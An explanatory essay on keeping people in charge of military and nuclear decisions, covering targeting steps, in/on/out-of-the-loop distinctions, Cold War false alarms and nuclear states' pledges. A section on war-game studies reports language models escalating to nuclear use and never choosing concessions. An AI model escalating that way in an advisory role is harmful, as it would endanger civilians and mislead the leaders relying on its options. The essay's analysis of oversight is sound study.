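# Keeping humans involved in security decisions: why almost everyone asks for it, and when it fails

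## The steps of a security decision and where a person can intervene

Human involvement in security decisions means that a person takes part in deciding whether a state uses force or takes some other step against a threat. The question is older than today's artificial intelligence (AI). A 1965 review for NASA already sorted control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. The question has become pressing because armed forces now use software to find targets, rank them and propose attacks, and because some weapons can pick out and strike a target without anyone approving the individual shot. Most governments respond by promising that people will stay in control. How much that promise is worth depends on which steps of the decision people take part in, and on what they can see and do at those steps.

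The debate concerns five kinds of decision. The gravest is whether to use nuclear weapons, which only the president can order in the United States. The most frequent in wartime is whether to attack a target such as a vehicle, a building or a person. The third is whether to shoot down an incoming missile, where the target is itself a weapon and the crew may have only seconds to decide. The fourth is whether a navy should stop a ship or an air force should turn an aircraft aside, often when there is no war. Human rights law matters a good deal in these cases because it applies in peacetime as well as wartime. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes this point about autonomous weapons in policing. The fifth is how to respond to a cyberattack, with options ranging from disconnecting an infected network to attacking the intruder's own computers.

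All five pass through roughly the same steps: sensing, identifying, assessing, recommending, authorising, acting and checking the result. Armed forces divide the sequence differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American manual on choosing and attacking targets, has six steps for targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reduce several countries' doctrines to four phases and warn that in practice these overlap and run in both directions.

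The importance of each step varies with the kind of decision. In missile defence, a machine may go from sensing to firing without stopping. In a nuclear crisis, the early steps may concern whether an attack is under way, and several nuclear states have worded their pledges to cover those steps. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes commitments to human involvement in actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision, which covers more than the order itself. In a cyber operation, the last step is the slowest, because it can take days, weeks or months to find out whether the operation worked.

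### One strike, from first sighting to damage report

In an invented case, two countries are at war, and staff officers on one side suspect that the enemy repairs rocket launchers in a two-storey vehicle workshop outside a town. They are right on Monday night, but before dawn on Wednesday the enemy moves the launchers out. Later that morning, about thirty people who have fled fighting nearby move in. The staff plan the strike for Wednesday afternoon.

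*Sensing* comes first. On Monday night a surveillance drone films two long trucks with covered loads driving into the workshop. Its operator, watching the live infrared picture, can move the aircraft, stay longer or make a second pass from the other side. People at later steps cannot easily make up for what she did not film. On Tuesday night her commander sends the drone elsewhere, so nobody sees the launchers leave.

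At the *identifying* step, software compares the video with stored images of military vehicles and labels the trucks as launcher transporters, with a score of 87 out of 100. An analyst can open the original video, notice that a timber lorry under a tarpaulin would look much the same, and reject the label or ask for a second source. In this example, the label is correct as of Monday. American doctrine places this "positive identification" in the fix step, two steps before anyone approves an attack, and an Italian reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places it at the same point for targets that come up at short notice. Somebody else has therefore usually identified the target before a commander considers what it is.

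*Assessing* falls to a planner and a legal adviser, and here the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, imposes three duties:

- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the civilian harm you expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military gain.
- Precaution: do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, which may mean another weapon, another hour or no attack.

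A workshop is ordinarily a civilian building. It becomes a lawful target only while its use contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a hotel that temporarily houses troops, and notes that treaty law presumes such a place to be civilian when there is doubt. The workshop is a lawful target on Monday night but almost certainly not by Wednesday afternoon, when expected civilian deaths have risen from near zero to thirty.

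The planner and the adviser have a map, a list of protected sites and an estimate of civilian casualties based on Monday's pictures. They can insist on new pictures, choose a smaller bomb or advise against the strike. Software may do some of the arithmetic, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding such a strike on casualty figures alone. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC said that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. It also accepted that well-designed software may help to reduce civilian harm.

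*Recommending* looks like clerical work, but it has a large effect. A ranking program puts the workshop fourth on a list of twelve targets and suggests a bomb and a time. A staff officer can reorder the list, remove the workshop, or note that the pictures of it are two days old. If he passes the list on unchanged, the commander sees an entry that doesn't show how old the pictures are. A known hazard at this step is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

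*Authorising* is the step most people mean when they speak of human control. The commander reads one page with a photograph, the score of 87, the casualty estimate and the lawyer's clearance. She can approve, refuse or postpone, or she can attach a condition, for example that the crew must see no civilians in the ten minutes before release. She cannot work out from that page what the trucks were, or that they have left.

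An aircrew carries out the *acting* step. They have a fresh view of the building, perhaps the first in two days, and can see washing on a line in the yard. They can hold the bomb and report back. Under American doctrine, they should keep checking what they are looking at until the engagement is over. Whether they manage it depends on how long they have over the target and what their orders have led them to expect.

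*Checking the result* cannot undo any deaths, but it can prevent the next mistake. The first damage report confirms that the bomb hit the building and estimates the destruction, so it may well record a success even if the strike was a mistake. An analyst who investigates longer can find out who was inside, correct the file, and delay strikes on other targets whose pictures are just as old.

The planner could have prevented these deaths by asking for new pictures, the commander by setting a condition, and the crew by trusting the washing line over the briefing. The analyst did the job properly and could not have helped, because the error arose after Monday. The commander had the most authority but some of the least information. The same people can also carry out several steps. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for much shorter coordination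 and approval, and a single crew may then have nearly all the chances to notice that something is wrong.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and campaigners usually describe a person's place in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human is *in the loop* if the system cannot act on a target until a person has selected it and authorised the action. A human is *on the loop* if the system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if no person can approve or stop the system's individual actions.

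Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which process is being described, so the answer can differ for the same machine. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because they steer and switch the system on and off. If the process is keeping the distance, the driver only monitors it and is on the loop. *Principles into Practice* gives a military example, the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop when identifying a hostile aircraft on radar and deciding to launch. The pilot is out of the loop while the missile flies to a set volume of sky, searches with its own radar and steers itself to the target.

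The workshop strike, as described so far, has a person in the loop, because a commander must approve the target before it is bombed. If the army ran short of analysts, it might let every label with a score above 80 go straight to the ranking program. Nobody would then watch Monday's video, so no person would approve or stop the individual label at the identification step. If the trucks were actually timber lorries, the commander would give a valid order to bomb a joinery. A spokesman could still truthfully tell reporters that there is a human in the loop, because the commander approves each strike.

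DiNapoli concludes from problems of this sort that the Pentagon should stop using the phrase "human in the loop" to evaluate AI. He objects that it sets no threshold for how much involvement is enough and that it draws attention away from what people do earlier on. Both objections are fair, but dropping the phrase altogether seems unnecessary, because most of the confusion goes away once a speaker says which step the human is involved in. For example, it is more accurate to say that the second version of the workshop strike had a human in the loop at authorisation but not at identification than to say only that it had a human in the loop.

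### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The debate involves two kinds of machine that leave people with different roles. A decision-support system is software that collects information, ranks options or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though governments dispute the official wording. Such a weapon need not be sophisticated, and the ICRC counts a landmine as one. Not every military drone qualifies, because, as Anews points out, a remotely operated drone may leave both targeting and the use of force entirely to its operator.

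The software in the workshop strike was decision support. In an autonomous version, the army might send a loitering munition over the town, set to hit anything shaped like a launcher transporter during the next two hours. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. The officer who releases it does not know which object it will strike, or where, or when, so he has to do the identifying and assessing beforehand for every possible strike. The ICRC says users must make sure that whatever might trigger the weapon, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be a lawful target. It doubts that anyone can do so without tight limits, and wants a treaty to confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, which would rule out a workshop. By its account, present practice is mostly close to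 this. Armed forces typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in, although the ICRC sees those habits loosening.

Blanchard and Bruun explain that when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian lorry as a launcher, it attacks the lorry unless something prevents it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is an extra safeguard, provided they are in a position to challenge the output. But decision-support software can also influence earlier steps, such as which buildings people look at, whereas an autonomous weapon operates while a mission is being carried out.

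The hardware does not always determine whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, markets with an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, operators in the field make the final decision on each target, which puts them in the loop. A change of orders or settings could put them back on the loop.

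Slack habits can have the same effect without any change of setting. Blanchard and Bruun describe a worst case in which operators passively approve whatever the software recommends, so that a decision-support system effectively works as an autonomous weapon. It is still true that "a human was involved", but that can mean three things. A person may be present, as the staff officer was when he handled the list. A person may be formally responsible, like the commander who signs the order and is legally accountable for it. Or a person may be able to change the outcome, which requires a way to notice that the launchers have gone, enough time to act, and the authority to stop the bomb. A commander with Monday's photograph and five minutes to decide is present and responsible. She is free to refuse, but she has no reason to from what is on the page. She can change the outcome if she has time to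 radio the crew and ask what they can see in the yard.

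## Why governments, armed forces and companies want a person to decide

Most people would say they want a commander involved because she can radio the crew before a strike and may save thirty lives. Lawyers, philosophers, generals and software companies have other reasons too. They think that some judgements belong to people, that somebody must answer for the result, that people may be slower to escalate a crisis, or that leaders should keep command of their own forces. Each reason faces a serious objection, and each requires something different of the person who decides.

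### Catching the machine's mistakes

Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who call for a human in the loop presumably picture someone like Stanislav Petrov. Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. It was a bad time for a false alarm because, less than four weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board.

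Shortly after midnight, the bunker's computers reported one intercontinental missile on its way from the United States, and then four more. Petrov suspected a malfunction but was far from certain. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, so an attack with five missiles made little sense. He also had doubts about Oko. Ground radar had picked up nothing, but it could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so this did not yet rule out an attack. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he told the Washington Post, in a press account held by the National Security Archive, a research group. He also told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack, which made reporting one the safer choice for his career.

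In the press account, he then decided not to notify his superiors, but according to Chatham House, a London think tank, he reported the warning to them as a false alarm. No missile arrived. Investigators later traced the error to a rare alignment of sunlight on high clouds with the satellites' orbits. His superiors praised him at first, but by his own account they then reprimanded him for leaving the incident out of the duty log. He believed they could not reward him without punishing the people responsible for the system.

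Petrov made a good decision under great stress, but the popular claim that he saved the world rests on the doubtful assumption that the Soviet Union would have fired as soon as its satellites reported an attack. According to Chatham House, the next step could have been a preliminary command, which would have prepared the chain of command to carry a launch order from someone else. Podvig (2025) describes Soviet control over nuclear weapons as centralised from the beginning. The leadership probably would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch, and officers had procedures for checking alarms, which were fairly common. A wrong report from Petrov would have alarmed an already frightened leadership further, but it would not have launched anything by itself.

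Two American cases are better documented. Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet strike. Attack simulation software had somehow got into the live warning display. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that operators could not mistake the pattern for anything smaller, so they could not have reasoned, as Petrov did, that there were too few missiles for a real attack. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, called the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. According to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling President Carter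 when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to Carter in a memo that accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). He wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles, and that they judged the alarm false in under six minutes. He found this reassuring. According to another release from the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown had an obvious interest in telling the president that the system worked.

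At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Crews ran to their bombers and started the engines. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip that put twos in place of zeros in the routine messages NORAD sent to other command posts. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that staff rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for it, and the crews started their engines again.

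In both American cases, the decisive step was comparing the display with the sensors, which a computer could do faster. NORAD did add software checks of this kind after 1980, but engineers can only build checks for faults they foresee, and apparently nobody had foreseen these. Petrov and the American officers also drew on a general sense of what a sensible enemy would do. That was a strong argument for relying on people in 1983. It is somewhat weaker now that language models are trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, although nobody should rely on them to apply it correctly.

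Petrov's success proves very little by itself. If officers wrongly confirm a false alarm with probability *p*, the chance that they get *n* alarms right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95 per cent confidence. For one success, that rate is 95 per cent. Hart and Goldwater report that American officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America from January 1979 to June 1980, and that none led to the final kind of conference, which brings in the president. The same calculation then gives a failure rate of at most about 2 per cent. There were 78 such conferences in 1979, so even a 2 per cent rate would mean one or two failures a year. Most of these alarms were also probably easy to dismiss. Only four events in the period led to the intermediate stage, a "threat assessment conference", and for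 four successes the limit is 53 per cent.

The record also contains only false alarms, so no case has tested whether an officer who dismisses them all year would dismiss a real attack too. On 3 October 1979 a radar reported with high confidence that a missile would land off the coast of Oregon. As Odom (1979) describes in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, the duty officers were supposed to make an emergency call to Brzezinski, Brown and the head of the armed forces, but they considered it and held off. They were right, because the radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, nevertheless complained the following month of "complacency" about false alerts. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that began amid stray data, but did not answer the question.

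In both American cases, people caught the error because they had a few minutes to check a second source that did not depend on the faulty computer. The cases are a good argument for giving a person an independent source and time to check it, but a much weaker argument for relying on a person who has neither.

### Judgement and dignity

Suppose the launchers had returned to the workshop on Wednesday while the thirty displaced people were still inside. The building would be a lawful target again, and the commander would have to decide whether thirty likely deaths were excessive in relation to destroying two launchers. No fixed ratio can settle this, because the answer depends on what the launchers are about to do, whether the army can hit them later on an open road, and how sure anyone is about the thirty people. Many lawyers conclude that a person must weigh these things for each attack, and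 the ICRC's view that the law binds the people who use a weapon supports that conclusion.

Anyone who defends human judgement has to admit that it is often terrible in war. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that machines might do better, because a robot has no comrades to avenge and, since it need not protect itself, can wait until someone shoots before it fires.

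Arkin's argument is about average performance, but the legal duty applies to each attack. Even if tests showed that a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, somebody would have to decide whether Wednesday's town resembled the test conditions. A machine that did well against tanks in a desert may do badly where families sleep in workshops. So it seems that better machines would leave people with fewer judgements to make during an attack, but people would still have to decide where to use them.

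The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong target. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued before the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a human being should decide whether to use lethal force and bear the moral weight of each life lost. On this view, a soldier whom a machine selects and kills suffers a wrong beyond death, because nobody considered whether he should die or had the chance to show him mercy.

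Artillery also kills without mercy, and the gunner usually cannot see the people he kills. A man bayoneted by an enemy out of hatred does not die with more dignity than one killed by a drone. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways but finds that they are not the only weapons that do. She advises campaigners not to rest their whole case on dignity.

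Defenders can answer that the gunner at least chose where and when to fire, and could have decided not to. This argument is somewhat persuasive against weapons that seek out people, but very weak against a system that shoots down missiles. It also applies to some arrangements that have a human in the loop. If a staff officer approves forty names in ten minutes, it is hard to claim that he considered whether each person should die.

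### Someone to answer for it

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, and asks who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that such things could happen, and if the system learned from experience, they could not have foreseen what it would do. The commander did not choose the target, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to blame him. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

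The obvious objection is that the commander is to blame because he chose to release a weapon whose behaviour he could not predict. We blame an owner who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground, even though he did not choose which child it would bite. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that we should ask whether the weapon distributes risk fairly among the people exposed to it, rather than who is responsible. They think governments have a duty to regulate its design and manufacture accordingly.

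I think the dog comparison closes part of the gap. It lets us blame someone for recklessness, but that is a lesser charge than killing men who were trying to surrender, and it may not be enough for a prosecutor who has to prove intent.

Requiring a person to approve every strike seems to close the remaining gap in responsibility, but that person may be blamed for something they could barely control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how this can happen to human operators after accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. In Elish's cases, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

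One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing instruments. They had little practice at this after years of reliable automation. The commander in the workshop strike is in a similar position. An inquiry would start with her because she signed the order, although she could not have learned from her one page that the launchers had gone.

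This is a reason to match blame to control. If a senior officer decided that every label scoring above 80 should go through unchecked, he should answer for the bombed joinery, and the commander should answer only for what she could have found out. It doesn't justify removing her, since an inquiry would then have even less evidence.

Ben Green thinks the promise of a human check can do harm before any accident happens. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on software that governments use for civilian decisions. He found that they rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people do badly. The policies also make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency that could never defend letting the software decide alone can buy it anyway and announce that a member of staff has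 the last word. Green wants agencies to show first that the tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review.

Whether a weak check is better than none depends on what the army would have done without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers stop 10 of the wrong ones. If the army would have used the program anyway, the reviewers have prevented 10 bad strikes. But suppose the army adopted the program only because people would review its targets, and would otherwise have found 100 targets by hand and got 5 wrong. Then 90 bad strikes go ahead instead of 5, so the promise of review has led to 85 more. Green's remedy would need adapting for armies, because they cannot hold public reviews of secret systems in the middle of a war. But an army could still meet his demand for evidence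 before adoption, because the evidence does not have to be public.

### Whether people escalate less

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several crises that might have led to it. Many people credit fear or a moral taboo, and doubt that a machine would have either. Researchers have tried to test this by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in war games.

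Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later work, though the models they tested are now old. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, tested five models in games among eight invented countries. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many points, but they could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

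Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, two models led nuclear-armed rivals loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

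In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland or went further. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. According to Payne's main text, Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war, although some of his footnotes describe those two cases as choices.

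Time pressure had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level above the threat of a strategic strike, and it won 75 per cent of its games. Testing it only without deadlines would have given a misleading picture of how it behaves under time pressure. However, Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline.

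These results do not show that people would have escalated less, because no people played. The scenarios strongly encouraged aggression. In some, a leader was told that the opportunity might never return, and one of the two leaders was described as inclined to take risks. Human players with the same instructions and nothing real to lose might also have used nuclear weapons. Not every model escalated, either. GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without going beyond nuclear signalling. A simulation also cannot show how a model would act with real weapons, or how a frightened president would treat its advice. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

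The human record is also less reassuring than it looks. Brzezinski was ready to retaliate based on two phone calls. Payne points out that 80 years is a short time, and that we can only study the crises that ended without nuclear use. But people have got through real crises, while the models have been tested only in games, where they often did badly. That weakly favours keeping the decision with people, and is a stronger reason to be careful about letting such models write the list of options a leader sees.

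### Keeping command

Leaders also want human control because they want their forces to obey them. If a weapon starts a fight during a ceasefire, they have lost control of a political decision. With nuclear weapons, this concern is older than AI, as the centralised Soviet system shows. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said on ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that pressing the button "must stay with the president".

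Yet leaders' wish to stay in command can also lead them to automate, because they may fear that an enemy will kill them and cut their communications before they can give an order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union addressed this fear with Perimeter, which the National Security Archive describes as a semi-automatic system. If it lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they leave people less control. Some leaders may also prefer machines because people can refuse orders or use their own judgement, as Petrov did.

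The best reply is that a leader who gains credibility this way gives up the chance to change his mind, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 show why he might want to. Even Perimeter kept a few people in the process. But those officers would have had very little information beyond what the system gave them, so they were better placed to carry out a dead leadership's orders than to detect a mistake.

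### How different reasons lead to the same sentence

If a commander approves a strike after looking at the page for ten seconds, a head of state who cares about command may be satisfied, because an officer under his authority gave the order. A prosecutor has someone to charge, though perhaps not the person responsible. Someone who wants a person to catch errors has gained almost nothing, and Heyns would hardly say that she had weighed the lives at stake. A company that supplied the software may also be satisfied if it mainly wanted somebody else to make the decision, but not if it knows how often the software fails and was counting on her to notice.

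All of them can still sign a sentence that promises human involvement, because it doesn't say which of these purposes the human serves. Specifying the purpose would force them to argue about time, information and authority, and some would withdraw. McGuire recalls that when he suggested the American pledge on nuclear weapons at the White House in 2021, defence officials were puzzled and let it into a policy document almost because they had bigger things to worry about. His former colleague Pranay Vaddi regards the later statement with China as a success because the same sentence appeared in both countries' accounts of a meeting, but he would not call it an agreement.

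McGuire also thinks that AI has to be used throughout the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry orders, and that it will greatly improve early warning. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that unconstrained AI in those systems will distort what leaders see and the choices they consider. They disagree about most of what happens before the president decides, but both support keeping a human in the loop.

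## What nuclear-armed states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over nuclear weapons, but their pledges differ in which steps they cover. A pledge can cover any of three steps: informing the leader, making the decision and executing it. Informing the leader includes everything behind the alerts of 1979 and 1980, from the satellites to the officers who judged the data. Execution means passing on the order, checking that it is genuine and launching the weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the specialist term for the sensors, networks, people and procedures that carry out these steps.

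In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest pledge. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, they promised to maintain human control and involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. They addressed the paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. That October, the Biden administration put nearly the same words into its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy. The joint paper came out before the American review, although Vaddi told ChinaTalk that Britain and France had followed the review.

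The table compares the main statements, mostly in wording collected by the Arms Control Association. "Implied" means the statement assumes a human decision or action without promising it.

| Statement | Key words | Informing | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| US, UK and France, July 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes | Implied | Yes |
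| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Same as July 2022 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No | Implied | Yes |
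| Pakistan, comment to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No | Yes | No |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | No | Implied | Implied |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No | Yes | No |
| Russia's NPT report, 2026 | human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
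| US NPT report, 2026 | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| France's NPT report, 2026 | Refers back to July 2022 | Yes | Implied | Yes |

### Reading the differences

The Seoul Blueprint came out of a summit on military AI attended by nearly 100 countries. According to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), it is not legally binding and sets no penalties. China took part but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to the shorter sentence with Biden. China seems to have been willing to promise that humans would make the decision, but not to promise anything about the systems that inform it. This interpretation rests only on comparing the two texts, and China may have objected to something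 else in the Blueprint, which covered much more than nuclear weapons.

Earlier in 2024, American officials had gone to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI with Chinese officials. Participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. An agreement about who decides to use nuclear weapons gave them little to fear. The newspaper describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which is far more than the White House statement says, as quoted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024). McGuire complains that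 people sometimes misstate the principle this way.

The American wording has also changed. In 2022 the United States promised human involvement in "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration's 2026 report leaves out the quoted words, so a government could now argue that a single officer somewhere in the warning process is enough. The change may just be tidier drafting. Congress's version, section 1638, is law, but it is a statement of policy about what AI "should not compromise", and its clause on human action concerns carrying out the president's order.

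Russia's sentence is harder to interpret. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article on the Russian report, calls it the first such Russian statement its author knows of. In one English translation Russia promises strict "control" by the highest leadership, and in another strict "oversight", which may be weaker. In December 2024, Russia opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection is fair, but nobody has defined "decisive role" either.

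Pakistan says it supports the principle, which is not quite a promise about its own weapons, but it also endorsed the Seoul Blueprint. The sentence in China's white paper does not mention nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, which makes it difficult to promise how it would control them. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, although "automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers.

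Both countries voted against the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding human control and oversight across all of NC3. The Assembly also urged nuclear states to publish policies for doing this and to report them voluntarily to international forums. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia among the nine. China abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that no nuclear weapons state voted in favour.

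Three Western governments thus opposed a demand close to their own pledge. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation objected to "a global governance regime" in response to a companion resolution about military AI in general. If the same worry explains the nuclear vote, the United States accepts the rule but opposed outside supervision of it.

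### What each wording leaves open to AI

Under the Biden–Xi wording, AI could do almost everything except choose to use nuclear weapons. It could classify radar tracks, dismiss alarms, estimate the size of an attack and draw up the president's options. After the president chose, it could also assign targets and transmit the order. Section 1638 would require a person to act in carrying out the order, but that requirement does not cover the warning systems. The 2022 wording covers the most, but it allows AI to help with any task as long as people keep control of the critical ones, which the signatories have not specified.

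*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes missile-warning software that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Suppose such a filter removes a track before any officer sees it. If removal counts as a critical action under the pledge, someone has to confirm every removal, which loses much of the time saved. If it does not count, the filter could hide a real missile without anyone breaking the pledge. A sensible compromise would be to keep the rejected tracks on a second screen, but none of the pledges requires this.

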